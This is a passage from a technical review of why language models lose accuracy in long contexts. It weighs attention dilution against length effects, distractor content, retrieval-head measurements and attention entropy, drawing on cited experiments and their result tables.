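| Context length (tokens) | Hard share | Llama-3.1-8B, rest filler | Llama-3.1-8B, rest random | Qwen2.5-7B, rest filler | Qwen2.5-7B, rest random |
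|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 20% | 69.5 | 64.5 | 37.6 | 29.3 |
| 64,000 | 40% | 76.3 | 73.4 | 54.1 | 49.9 |
| 32,000 | 80% | 75.1 | 73.6 | 56.3 | 53.0 |

Cutting the context from 128,000 tokens to 64,000 by removing random passages raises accuracy by 9 points in Llama and 21 in Qwen. Removing repeated filler instead achieves most of that gain, 7 and 16 points. Based on the measured margins, all the filler together contributes only about 1% as much to the softmax denominator as the hard text does, so removing it should hardly change attention to the target. Competition from random passages can therefore explain only a small part of the gain from removing them.

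Some of the harm at 128,000 tokens thus seems to come from an effect of length that the formula omits because it treats scores as fixed. The margins are averages over a small set of retrieval heads, so filler may take more attention in other heads. The longer context may also change the scores. Llama-3.1-8B supports at most 128,000 tokens, and shortening the context from 64,000 to 32,000 tokens brought little or no further gain. A model that is weak near its context limit would produce the same pattern.

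Gao and colleagues also shortened contexts while keeping the share of hard text at 20%, 50% or 80%. Accuracy rose as the contexts shrank, and the three curves nearly coincided. The researchers interpreted these results as the effect of length alone. But a context that shrinks to a fifth of its size at a constant mixture also loses four fifths of its hard distractors, so dilution predicts a gain too. The overlap of the curves is harder to explain by dilution, because a context with 80% hard text has four times as much of it as a context of the same length with 20%.

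### Length with nothing to compete

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to remove all competition. They took problems that models solve well in short contexts and put up to 30,000 tokens between the problem statement (the target) and the final question. The problems came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), HumanEval (programming) and VarSum, a simple task of their own in which the model adds three of 50 listed numbers.

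The added text was ordinary essays in the first version and whitespace in the second. In the third, the whitespace came before the problem statement, so that the statement and question were adjacent. In the last, the added tokens were masked, so that the model could attend only to the problem and the question, at the same distance as before. The table shows how many points of accuracy Llama-3.1-8B lost with 30,000 added tokens.

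| Task | Accuracy with nothing added | Essays between | Whitespace between | Whitespace in front | Masked tokens between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarSum | 96–97% | 85.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| GSM8K | 86–88% | 12.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 19.6 |
| MMLU | 63% | 24.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| HumanEval | 57% | 47.6 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 50.0 |

The other open model, Mistral-7B, lost 11 to 30 points with whitespace between the parts, 8 to 17 with whitespace in front of them, and 8 to 34 with masked tokens. Llama could still recite nearly all the MMLU problems word for word, so failing to find the problem statement doesn't fully explain the losses.

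Distance between the target and the question is not the only cause of the loss. When the whitespace was placed in front, leaving the target and question side by side, Llama lost almost as much on MMLU as it did with 30,000 tokens between them. Distance did seem to matter on VarSum, where moving the target and question together cut the loss by more than half.

Masking tests dilution most directly because masked tokens add nothing to the softmax denominator. Whitespace tokens still take some attention, so 30,000 of them could in principle dilute the target. If dilution were the whole explanation, masking should have restored accuracy to its short-context level, but accuracy stayed far below it.

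### Is masked text a fair test of length?

Liu tested this question with the masked version of the river trials. On Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens, accuracy fell 46 points when the neutral filler was masked but did not fall when the same filler was visible. Across the three kinds of filler, accuracy was between 0.96 and 0.99 with the filler visible and between 0.48 and 0.54 with it masked. At 8,000 tokens, accuracy with masking was still 0.93.

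If length did the harm, visible filler should hurt at least as much as masked filler. Liu argues that masked filler hurts more because masking creates an input unlike anything in training. The position numbers jump by thousands between one readable token and the next. A model trained on ordinary text has seen distant tokens many times, but always with other readable tokens in between. The harm from masking therefore includes the effect of this gap and doesn't measure the effect of length alone.

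The figures from Du and colleagues are partly consistent with this. Llama did slightly or much worse with masked tokens than with visible whitespace on all four tasks, and on GSM8K it even did worse with masked tokens than with essays. Masking text should remove any harm it does by competing for attention, so the masking must have added some other harm. Mistral's performance, however, dropped less with masked tokens than with whitespace on three of the four tasks.

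The reply also weakens masking as a test of dilution. If a model still fails after an experimenter masks the distractors, the gaps left by masking might be the cause. Deleting the distractors avoids the gaps but also shortens the context, so any improvement could be due to the shorter length.

Liu's reply has limits. The size of the masking effect varies by model, and on Qwen2.5-0.5B it was only 0.1 to 0.4 nats. The 46-point figure comes from retrieving a code, while Du and colleagues tested mathematics, programming and exam questions. When Liu repeated their masking experiment on MMLU with two other models, accuracy fell by 11 to 18 points at 30,000 masked tokens, which replicates the original finding. Liu reports MMLU results with visible filler only up to 4,096 tokens, on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Accuracy was 59.1% with nothing added, 57.5% with neutral filler and 53.9% with masked filler.

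Whitespace was much worse, at 36.0%, though it did no such harm at 2,048 tokens. One reading is that added text can do serious damage even when it has no meaning, since whitespace is visible to the model and leaves no gap in the positions. But runs of thousands of blank tokens are also rare in training data. If ordinary filler lowers the score by less than 2 points and blanks lower it by 23, blanks are a poor stand-in for length in general, including in the experiments that put whitespace in front.

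The essays are the closest thing to a normal, visible control at 30,000 tokens. They are ordinary prose without gaps and are unrelated to the exam questions or the programs, yet Llama still lost between 12 and 85 points with them. Abnormal input is therefore unlikely to account for all the losses that Du and colleagues found. This doesn't prove that length alone is harmful, because essays may compete for attention more than random numbers do.

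The type of task probably explains much of the disagreement. Copying a code takes one successful lookup, whereas adding three variables takes several, and the model has to retain the results through further processing. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) similarly reports that irrelevant text substantially hurt performance on questions that combine several facts, while performance on questions answered by a single span of text stayed fairly stable. Llama-3.1-8B also fits this pattern in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. When repeated filler grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, its score fell 16.5 points on HotpotQA and between 1 and 4 points on the three datasets of simpler questions. Qwen2.5-7B doesn't fit, since its score fell most on Natural Questions.

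### When the question shares few words with the target

The river question is very easy to match because the prompt ends with the target's opening words. An attention head can find the code by matching the repeated phrase, which probably gives the target a much higher score than neutral text.

In *NOLIMA*, Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) removed this help. Their benchmark hides a sentence in a long text, as older tests do, but the question and the sentence share hardly any words. In one example, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the hidden sentence says that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. They also removed from the surrounding text passages that could pass for an answer and words similar to those in the question, so the added text should contain few hard distractors.

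Length matters a great deal on this test. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports two unmodified models' scores on it and on a question-answering task from RULER, another long-context benchmark.

| Model and task | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RULER | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
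| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, RULER | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% |

As the context grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell by more than half on NoLiMa and by about a tenth on RULER. Qwen3-4B's score on NoLiMa fell by nearly nine tenths.

Hong and colleagues point out that 72.4% of NoLiMa's questions need outside knowledge, so it tests that knowledge as well as the ability to find a target that shares few words with the question. For their own experiment, they wrote eight possible targets for each question. Each answered the question, but some were worded more like it than others. They measured this similarity with embedding models, which turn text into vectors that can be compared. In short contexts, the better models found even the least similar targets. As the context grew, accuracy fell faster for the less similar ones. The question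 and target stayed the same while the irrelevant text grew, so the difficulty of the pair can't by itself explain the drop.

Dilution gives a simple account of both results. A target that matches the question poorly gets a lower attention score, so its margin over ordinary text is smaller. Suppose a well-matched target has a margin of 12 nats over every other token and a poorly matched one has 8. At 1,000 tokens, their shares of the attention weight are 0.99 and 0.75, which may be enough for a right answer in both cases. Adding neutral text to reach 32,000 tokens lowers the first share only to 0.84 but the second to 0.09.

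This would also reconcile NoLiMa with Liu's finding that neutral text is harmless, because the amount of text matters when the margin is small, and the river question keeps it large. But nobody measured the margins in these experiments, and the drop could have another cause. For example, a long context might lower the target's own score by making it harder for the model to connect the museum with Helsinki.

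### The same sentences in a different order

Hong and colleagues also shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, which removed the flow of ideas without changing the length or the words. All 18 models did better with the shuffled text, although the researchers had expected the target to stand out more in a coherent essay.

If shuffling left the attention scores unchanged, dilution would predict no difference, so shuffling must change the scores or affect the models in some other way. Coherent prose might lead earlier layers to build richer representations of each passage, which could then draw more attention. This is speculation, and Hong and colleagues propose no mechanism.

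Their tests of topic gave less consistent results. They placed targets about writing and about information retrieval in two collections, essays by the investor Paul Graham and scientific papers. In the essays, models found the off-topic target more easily, as expected if similar text competes more. In the papers, the target's topic made hardly any difference. With only two collections, it is hard to say which result is typical.

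They also ran a more realistic comparison with LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about a user's past conversations. The 306 full prompts averaged about 113,000 tokens, and each had a short version of about 300 tokens with only the parts needed for the answer. Every model did better on the short versions, even those that reasoned before answering. Users would care about this result more than any other in the report, but it can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content, because the full prompts are nearly 400 times as long and also contain irrelevant chat and misleading passages.

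### Do stronger models still lose accuracy with length?

Harm from neutral text seems to shrink as models improve. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy with repeated filler fell from 92% at 4,000 tokens to 86% at 128,000, while Qwen3-Next-80B's was 95% at both lengths. Replacing the filler with hard distractors lowered Qwen3-Next-80B's accuracy at 128,000 tokens from 95% to 78%. Du and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still added variables perfectly with 30,000 tokens of whitespace inserted, and their other scores changed by at most 7 points at that length.

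Resistance to rivals also depends more on a model's size than on the length of its context window. When Wang and Sun scored 30 open models on how well they withstood repeated updates, size predicted the score and window length did not, although together they explained only 26% of the variation.

*GraphNIAH* (2026) tests newer models on reasoning over real-world graphs hidden in much longer contexts. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44% at 200,000, 500,000 and 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 64% to 60% at the same lengths. Neither change was statistically significant, but the test was too small to detect a moderate effect, since even an 11-point drop didn't reach significance.

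The type of surrounding text had no clear effect either. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 88% when the surrounding text was essays and 72% when it was computer code, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. However, essays, code and Wikipedia articles are all ordinary text, and switching between them is a much milder test than adding sentences that nearly answer the question.

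## Does the attention left on the target predict the errors?

If dilution causes the errors, target attention should be lower in the trials a model gets wrong than in those it gets right. Target attention can be measured in many ways, since Llama-3.1-8B alone has 1,024 attention heads and each computes a new set of weights at every token.

### Which heads count?

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that few attention heads retrieve facts from the context. They hid a sentence in contexts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, asked a question about it, and recorded each head's attention weights as the model wrote its answer. A head hits a token when the token it weights most lies in the hidden sentence and matches the one the model is writing. Its retrieval score is the share of the sentence's tokens that it hits, averaged over about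 600 trials per model. Only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and 45% to 73% scored exactly zero. Wu and colleagues call the high scorers retrieval heads.

They also disabled the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of all attention heads, and every model's score on the hidden-sentence test fell below 50%. Disabling random heads did much less harm. Retrieval heads are therefore a sensible place to measure attention to the target, at least for tasks that involve copying.

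A copying test can miss heads that find the right passage without repeating its words. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) scores heads by the attention weight that the question's tokens place on the passage with the answer, averaged over those tokens and over example questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads by this measure were also in the top 32 by the copying measure. Removing the 32 query-focused heads made the model fail the hidden-sentence test almost completely, while removing the 32 copying heads caused a much smaller drop.

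Two reasonable definitions thus select mostly different heads, and any fixed list of retrieval heads is a simplification. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) reports that the heads that retrieve information change from one generated token to the next, and that other heads cannot replace the ones active at a given step. *PeekKV* (2026) reports that heads outside the retrieval set can also play a leading role on tasks that involve more than recall.

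Averaging over every layer and head, as *LongCrafter* (2026) does, avoids having to choose among them but hides much of the signal. If attention weight on the target falls by 0.4 in each of 30 retrieval heads out of 1,000 heads in total, the overall average falls by only 0.012.

Liu chose the eight heads that put the most weight on the target in the short baseline. That baseline contains little except the target sentence and the question, so even a head that spreads its weight evenly would give the target a sizeable share. If some of the eight are heads of this kind, their attention to the target will fall in any longer context, whether or not the model still finds the code. The selection could also have missed heads that single out the target only when the context contains competing text.

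### From which token, and with or without the sink?

Liu measures attention at the last token before the answer. Zhang and colleagues average it over the whole question, and Wu and colleagues measure it at each answer token as the model writes it. These measurements can disagree. If a head at the word "river" in the question has already retrieved the code, a later head can copy it from there to the final token. The final token would then show little attention on the target even though retrieval worked.

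Liu also measures attention only before the first token of the code, but the outcome is the loss in log-probability for the entire code, which takes three to five tokens depending on the model.

Attention sinks also make target attention harder to interpret. Suppose one head gives 0.3 of its weight to the target, 0.6 to a sink and 0.1 to distractors, and another gives 0.3 to the target, 0.1 to the sink and 0.6 to distractors. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the target supplies most of the content in the first head's output, but only a third of it in the second's. Excluding the sink would show this difference, because the target's share of the remaining weight is 0.75 in the first head and 0.33 in the second. *PeekKV* excludes the sink when scoring heads, but Liu doesn't, so a shift of weight from the target to the sink looks the same in Liu's data as a shift to a rival statement.

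### What 126,473 trials show

Liu compared log(1/target attention) and log(context length) as predictors of the loss, using contexts of 512 to 2,048 tokens. The table shows how much of the variance in loss a linear fit on each predictor explains.

| Model | Trials | Explained by log inverse target attention | Explained by log length | Extra loss per nat of log inverse attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
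| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32,318 | 35% | 3% | 1.40 nats |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40,632 | 58% | 5% | 2.22 nats |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 9,325 | 41% | 7% | 1.68 nats |
| OLMo-2-1B | 42,005 | 35% | 2% | 3.97 nats |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,193 | 45% | 8% | 2.75 nats |

Attention on the target predicts the loss far better than length does in every model. In contexts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, attention explained 32% of the variance in loss for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 33% for Llama-3.2-3B, while length explained 2% and 3%. Attention also predicts the loss among trials with the same length and target position, so the two are not correlated only because both change as contexts grow.

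Length was unlikely to explain much of the variance because it varied by only a factor of four within each comparison, while the content ranged from random numbers to direct contradictions. The low figures for length fit Liu's finding that neutral filler did almost no harm to most of the models, but we can't infer from them what happens when the context grows from 1,000 tokens to a million.

When target attention is half as large, the probability of the right code is about 4.7 times lower in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 16 times lower in OLMo-2-1B. If the probability were proportional to target attention, it would only halve, and each slope in the last column would be 1.

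A straight line also fits the data poorly in places. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stays near zero until target attention falls to about 0.35, roughly half its short-context level, and then rises steeply. Liu interprets this as a threshold below which the model fails abruptly. The other models have thresholds at different points.

All of these results are correlations, since Liu never changed the attention weights directly.

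### The prediction depends on rivals

In the contexts without a rival statement, target attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variance in loss, partly because the models lost little in those trials and there was little variance to explain. Nearly all of the predictive power therefore comes from contexts in which another sentence gave a different code for the river.

Nothing marks one code as correct, so rival codes would produce a correlation between attention and loss even in a model with no retrieval problem. A head that matches the target and a rival equally well splits its attention between them, and a model that retrieves both codes should split its probability between them too. Each extra rival therefore lowers both the attention on the target and the probability of the right code.

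Qwen2.5-1.5B lost more than it would have by dividing the probability evenly among the codes. In 2,048-token contexts, it lost 1.37 nats on average with one rival, 2.24 with two, and 3.45 with six or more, whereas an even split would give losses of 0.69, 1.10 and at least 1.95 nats. However, a model that commits to one code at random has a higher average loss than one that hedges. If it gives 93% to one of two codes and picks the right one half the time, its average loss is 1.37 nats, which matches the measured value. The data therefore fit a model that finds both codes and guesses overconfidently.

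The threshold has a similar alternative explanation. If the target gets about 0.7 of the attention weight without a rival, a rival that ties with it leaves 0.35 for each. The steep rise in loss could then mark the point where a rival overtakes the target, rather than the minimum attention the model needs. Trials that used only neutral filler to push target attention well below 0.35 would distinguish the two explanations. If the model still answered correctly, the threshold would be due to the rivals.

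Liu also found that once target attention is known, the number of rivals explains at most another 4 percentage points of the variance. We would expect this if rivals caused errors by taking attention from the target. But any weight the target loses to a rival goes to that rival, so low target attention could instead be a good measure of how much of the rival's code the head copied.

### How close do distractors come before the softmax?

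Gao and colleagues measured scores instead of weights, partly because many weights at 128,000 tokens were so small that the computer's number format rounded them to zero. Scores also show the size of the margins, which the theory of dilution is about.

They adapted the query-focused method to find retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B. In each setting, they used 50 questions to choose the heads and 150 others to measure the margins. The choice was stable: the top 16 heads' scores correlated at about 0.96 between the two sets.

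These heads gave the margins of 7 to 10 nats over repeated filler and 2 to 3 nats over hard distractors. The factor of about 340 between a hard token and a filler token comes from the average difference between the two margins, 5.83 nats. The smaller Llama-3.2-1B had a larger average difference, 6.52 nats.

The ratio depends on the mixture. With 1% hard text, the difference was 8.0 nats, which makes a hard token worth about 3,000 filler tokens. With 90% hard text, it was 4.1 nats, or about 60 filler tokens. Even with fixed margins, the dilution formula predicts that the first hard distractors cause the largest drop. Because the margins change with the mixture, the early drop should be even steeper.

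These margins come from the average score of all tokens in a passage, but the highest scores have far more influence on the softmax. For example, a 100-token passage in which one token scores 10 and the rest score 0 has the same average as one in which every token scores 0.1, but it adds about 200 times as much to the denominator. Hard passages may contain a few high-scoring tokens, such as names from the question, so the factor of 340 is only a rough guide to how attention divides.

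Selecting heads by raw score has a related weakness, because adding a constant to all of a head's scores raises its rank but leaves its attention weights unchanged. A head that scores every token at 20 would rank above one that gives the target 10 and everything else 0. The selected heads did separate the target from both kinds of distractor, so this probably affected which heads were selected more than the overall pattern.

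Gao and colleagues did not relate margins to errors trial by trial, but we can compare the two roughly. The table uses a 125-token target passage in a 128,000-token context, with margins of 8.5 nats for filler and 2.5 nats for hard text. It assumes that scores are equal within each kind of passage. The accuracy is for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions.

| Hard share of distractors | Estimated target attention | Measured accuracy |
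|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.83 | 87.0% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 72.5% |
| 100% | 0.01 | 62.0% |

Both columns fall most in the first step, as dilution predicts. But the model still answers most questions correctly when the estimated attention has fallen by a factor of about 70, so low average attention across retrieval heads doesn't imply a wrong answer. The model may have known some of the answers from training, and some heads may have kept much larger margins than the average.

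### A retriever with up to 10,000 documents

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tracked target attention in much longer contexts in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*. They trained BlockSearch, a retriever built on the 0.6-billion-parameter model Qwen3-0.6B. BlockSearch receives a collection of documents, each labelled with a four-digit code, followed by a search query, and has to write the code of the document that answers the query. The collections ranged from 500 to 10,000 documents. The largest one from MS MARCO, a set of web search questions and passages, held about 950,000 tokens.

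The design removes two complications of ordinary long contexts. Position numbers restart at each document and the query always starts at position 300, so adding documents doesn't move the target farther from the query. Each document's tokens attend only to that document, so adding documents doesn't change the target's key and value vectors either.

BlockSearch gave the right code for 95.8% of MS MARCO queries with 500 documents and for 0.2% with 10,000. To find out what had changed inside the model, Gollapudi and colleagues examined layer 19 of 28 (numbered from 0), where the first digit of the answer begins to emerge. They took measurements at the last token of the query, just before that digit.

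An attention layer's output is a weighted sum over tokens, so it splits exactly into a part from the target's tokens and a part from all the others. Gollapudi and colleagues calculated the target's share by dividing the norm of its part by the norm of the whole output. The two parts can point in different directions, so their shares need not add up to one.

With 500 documents, the target's part of the output had a length of 43.0 and the whole output had a length of 47.5, a share of 0.91. With 10,000 documents, the lengths were 0.2 and 30.3, a share of 0.01. The whole output shrank by only about 36%, so later layers still received a strong signal, but hardly any of it came from the target.

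Most of the replacement came from the content of wrong documents, whose share rose from 0.28 to 0.87. The share from the documents' first tokens, which are all the same and act as an attention sink in many heads, rose only from 0.21 to 0.35. With 10,000 documents, the model still gave 78 different codes for 100 queries, so it wasn't falling back on one default answer.

In a second retriever, built on SmolLM2-360M, the same measure fell from 0.64 to 0.00. Gemini 3 Flash, tested on the same documents without special training, fell from 95.0% to 16.2% accuracy, but nobody outside Google can check whether its attention behaved the same way.

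### Heads can rank the target first and still lose it

A head may give the target the highest score of any document and still give it very little attention. If the target scores 10 and 100,000 other tokens each score 4, the target ranks first but gets less than 1% of the attention.

Gollapudi and colleagues checked for this by giving each document the score of its highest-scoring token. They then counted the queries for which at least one of the 16 heads in layer 19 ranked the target first. The results were 98% with 500 documents, 51% with 2,500, 33% with 5,000 and 8% with 10,000. BlockSearch itself gave the right code for 95.8%, 43.8%, 18.8% and 0.2% of queries at those sizes. (One row in their main table of results lists values near 100% for the same head measure at every size, which contradicts both these figures and their discussion of them.)

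Some heads thus still found targets that the model failed to report. But counting a success whenever any of 16 heads is right is generous, because the model has no label identifying the correct head. When Gollapudi and colleagues ranked the documents by the sum of the heads' scores, the target came first for only 6% of queries with 5,000 documents and for none with 10,000. By then, most individual heads also failed to find the target, so weak weights on a correctly ranked document can't fully explain the errors.

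*DySCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model. The researchers gave the model a list of links between nodes and asked it to follow a path, looking up one link at a time. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, the model's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. Query-focused retrieval heads still ranked the right link among the top 5% in most steps, but their total attention weight on it fell sharply, roughly in line with accuracy.

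Ye and colleagues conclude that the heads find the right link but their signal is diluted. But their ranking criterion is loose, because in a list of 1,000 links, the right one can be in the top 5% while 49 wrong ones score higher. If even one of those scores clearly higher, the head has picked the wrong link, and dilution is not the only problem.

### Is the BlockSearch collapse dilution in the strict sense?

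Gollapudi and colleagues call the collapse attention dilution, but their appendix shows that the target's score also fell, which does not happen in strict dilution. The table gives medians over the six heads in layer 19 that carry the retrieval signal. Six other heads act as sinks and give the target about the same weight as any other document, so including them would have hidden most of the change.

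The fourth column is an added calculation. It starts from the measured attention at 500 documents and assumes that the rest of the denominator grows in proportion to the number of documents and nothing else changes.

| Documents | Right code given | Target attention, measured | Target attention if only the number of documents mattered | Target's highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8% | 0.823 | 0.82 | 25.3 |
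| 1,000 | 75.2% | 0.478 | 0.70 | 24.7 |
| 2,500 | 43.8% | 0.102 | 0.48 | 23.4 |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 0.018 | 0.32 | 19.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.002 | 0.19 | 13.9 |

The twentyfold increase in documents would by itself leave the target with about a fifth of the attention, but its measured share was a hundred times smaller. The ratio of the target's attention to all other attention fell by a factor of about 2,800, or 7.94 nats. The increase in documents accounts for 3.00 nats (log 20), and Gollapudi and colleagues attribute the other 4.94 to a fall in the target's score relative to those of other documents.

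The drop in the target's raw score from 25.3 to 13.9 overstates its fall relative to the other documents, because their scores fell too and shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change the softmax output. The log of the other documents' summed exponentials fell by 2.57 nats, even though there were twenty times as many documents. For an average document, that is a fall of 5.57 nats, compared with about 10.5 for the target.

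Some of the 4.94 nats may still be strict dilution, because the larger collections were also harder. For each of 400 queries, Gollapudi and colleagues added 24 hard distractors, documents that resembled a good answer. The full collection contained all 24 for each query, but the smaller ones contained every query's target plus a random selection of the other documents. A collection of 500 therefore held an average of only one hard distractor for every four queries. As the collection grew twentyfold, the number of hard distractors grew almost a hundredfold, which could have enlarged the denominator by much more than a factor of 20 without changing the target's score.

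The rest probably comes from the query. Added documents can't affect the target's keys, apart from small changes due to its code, which Gollapudi and colleagues checked and found unimportant, so a real change in the target's score must come from the query vector. The layers below 19 also attend to the whole collection, and if they draw on the wrong documents, the vector that reaches layer 19 will represent the question less well. The outputs for different queries did become much more alike, with their median cosine similarity (1 for identical directions) rising from 0.47 to 0.90.

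If this is right, dilution in earlier layers lowers the target's score in later ones, and the distinction between a larger denominator and a lower score holds within one layer but not across the model. Nobody has tested this directly. A test could combine the query vector from the 500-document run with the keys from the 10,000-document run and measure how much attention to the target returns.

BlockSearch was also never trained on more than 256 documents at once. Its queries may have become worse because it had never learned to form them with so much text in context, regardless of what happened to the attention weights in the layers below.

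### Is the harm in the lost attention or in what replaces it?

Distractors can both draw attention away from the target and supply a wrong answer in its place. In BlockSearch, every distractor has its own code, so almost any attention the target loses goes to a document containing a wrong answer.

Wu and colleagues saw different errors depending on where the retrieval heads attended. When their models copied irrelevant text from the context, these heads were active but focused on the wrong passage. When the models invented an answer, the heads mostly attended to the first token, the usual attention sink. Attention to the target would be low in both cases, so it could predict that the model would fail but not which error it would make.

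*Looking Is Not Picking* (2026) changed attention directly in an experiment on tool use. Four models had to choose the right tool from descriptions in the prompt while the experimenters added a constant to the attention scores of one description. Raising that constant from −12 to +12 for the right tool's description increased the rate of correct choices from 19% to 97%. Raising the attention scores of a wrong tool's description instead lowered the probability of the right tool to 2%.

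This is causal evidence that attention can decide the answer, which Liu's trials can't provide. But it doesn't separate the two kinds of harm, because boosting a wrong tool also adds its content to the output. The changes were extreme, since a constant of 12 multiplies a description's odds of receiving attention by about 160,000. Part of the benefit also came from copying, because the boosted text included the tool's name. Boosting only the rest of the description corrected 44% of the errors but did considerable damage elsewhere.

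Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, used much shorter inputs to try to separate lost attention from wrong content. Fifteen models read sequences of 24 letters and judged whether each letter matched the target, which was the letter a fixed number of places earlier, from one to six. Some letters were lures, which matched the current letter but were near the target position instead of at it. When a model wrongly accepted a lure, its most important heads had given a neighbouring position more attention than the target in 91% to 96% of cases. When a model missed a real match two to four places back, those heads had attended elsewhere in only 7% to 16% of cases. Low attention on the target was therefore common when models accepted lures but not when they missed these matches.

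Gong then compared two remedies, using a standard measure of how well the models tell matches from non-matches. The unmodified models scored around 0.9 on the four-back task. Sharpening the attention of the top three heads raised scores by a median of at most 0.05. Removing half of the information about which letter each distractor was, while leaving the target intact, raised them by 0.60. Gong concludes that the content of the distractors causes most of the harm.

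That comparison does not fully separate the effect of misleading content from the effect of attention. Gong removed the letter information from the residual stream at every layer, which affects both the keys and the values. A lure whose letter is blurred supplies less misleading content, but it also matches the query less well and should draw less attention. Removing the information from the values alone would leave that layer's attention weights unchanged and show how much of the improvement comes from the content.

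## What does attention entropy show?

Measuring target attention requires knowing which tokens contain the answer. Attention entropy can be computed from a head's weights alone, so it works on any text, and researchers often use it to check whether attention spreads out as the context grows. But entropy doesn't depend on which tokens get the weight, so a head can have low entropy and still give almost no weight to the target.

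### Definition and bounds

For one head at one query position,

entropy = −sum of w · log w over all n tokens

where w is a token's attention weight. Entropy is 0 when one token gets all the weight and log n when every token gets 1/n. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and exp(entropy) converts the result into a number of tokens. An entropy of 3 nats, for example, means that attention is as spread out as an even split over about 20 tokens.

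Attention entropy rises with temperature, the number by which the softmax divides every score, unless all the scores are equal. If β is one divided by the temperature, the derivative of entropy with respect to β is −β times the variance of the scores, weighted by attention. This variance is positive whenever the scores differ, so entropy falls as β rises and therefore rises with temperature.

Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, raised the temperature in every attention head to spread attention more evenly, using a model trained on facts about fictional authors. The model's loss rose much more on words that carried facts than on grammatical words such as "is" and "the". This suggests that forcing attention to spread damages recall, but the model learned these facts in training and did not have to find them in its context.

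Entropy also has to rise with length if the scores are bounded. By the dispersion theorem, if the highest and lowest scores are at most δ apart, no weight can exceed exp(δ)/n. Then −log w is at least log n − δ for every token. Entropy is the weighted average of −log w, so

log n − δ ≤ entropy ≤ log n

With δ fixed, entropy divided by log n approaches 1 as n grows. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) calls this complete dispersion. The convergence can be very slow. With a spread of 5.7 nats, the average in the smaller Gemma model, the formula only guarantees an entropy of at least 8.1 nats at a million tokens, out of a maximum of 13.8.

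Sparse alternatives to softmax, such as entmax, give a weight of exactly zero to any token that scores below a threshold. If s tokens keep some weight, entropy is at most log s, however long the context, so a head that keeps 32 tokens has an entropy of at most about 3.5 nats. Vasylenko and colleagues show that if s grows only as the square root of the context length n, entropy is at most half of log n in the limit. These limits hold whether or not the target is among the tokens that the head keeps.

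### Why entropy and target attention can disagree

Suppose a head gives the target a weight of 0.5 and divides the other half evenly among 1,000 tokens. Its entropy is about 4.1 nats, which suggests diffuse attention, but the target supplies half of the head's output. A second head gives one distractor a weight of 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 evenly among 1,000 tokens, one of which is the target. Its entropy is about 0.13 nats, but the target's weight is 0.00001, or 1/50,000 of its weight in the first head.

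An exact formula shows where the disagreement comes from. If a is the target attention, then

entropy = h(a) + a · (entropy within the target) + (1 − a) · (entropy within all other text)

Here h(a) = −a log a − (1 − a) log(1 − a), which is at most 0.69 nats, and the entropy within each part is calculated after rescaling that part's weights to sum to one. In a long context the last term is usually the largest, and it describes only how the head divides weight among distractors. If the first head above still put 0.5 of its weight on the target but spread the rest over 32,000 tokens instead of 1,000, its entropy would rise by 1.7 nats.

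For this reason, *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), which studies counting tasks with several targets, separately reports the total attention on the targets and the entropy of how that attention is divided among them.

The earlier example of a target that scores 10 among distractors that score 0 shows what entropy can separate.

| Case | Target weight | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
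| 1,000 distractors | 0.96 | 0.5 |
| Dilution: 32,000 distractors | 0.41 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 distractors, target's score falls to 6.5 | 0.40 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 distractors, one of which scores 10.35 | 0.41 | 0.9 |
| 32,000 distractors, target swaps scores with one of them | 0.00002 | 6.8 |

The target loses about the same amount of attention in the three middle rows. Entropy rises sharply in two of them but barely rises in the one where a single distractor overtakes the target. The last row has the same weights as the dilution row, assigned to different tokens, so its entropy is identical. High entropy therefore shows that a head has spread its attention, but not whether the attention was diluted or went to the wrong tokens.

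### Measurements as the context grows

In an early demonstration with a trained model, Veličković and colleagues asked Gemma 2B for the largest number in a list and plotted the attention entropy of each first-layer head as the list grew. Entropy rose, but we should expect some rise in any head that attends to the whole list, because the maximum possible entropy, log n, rises too.

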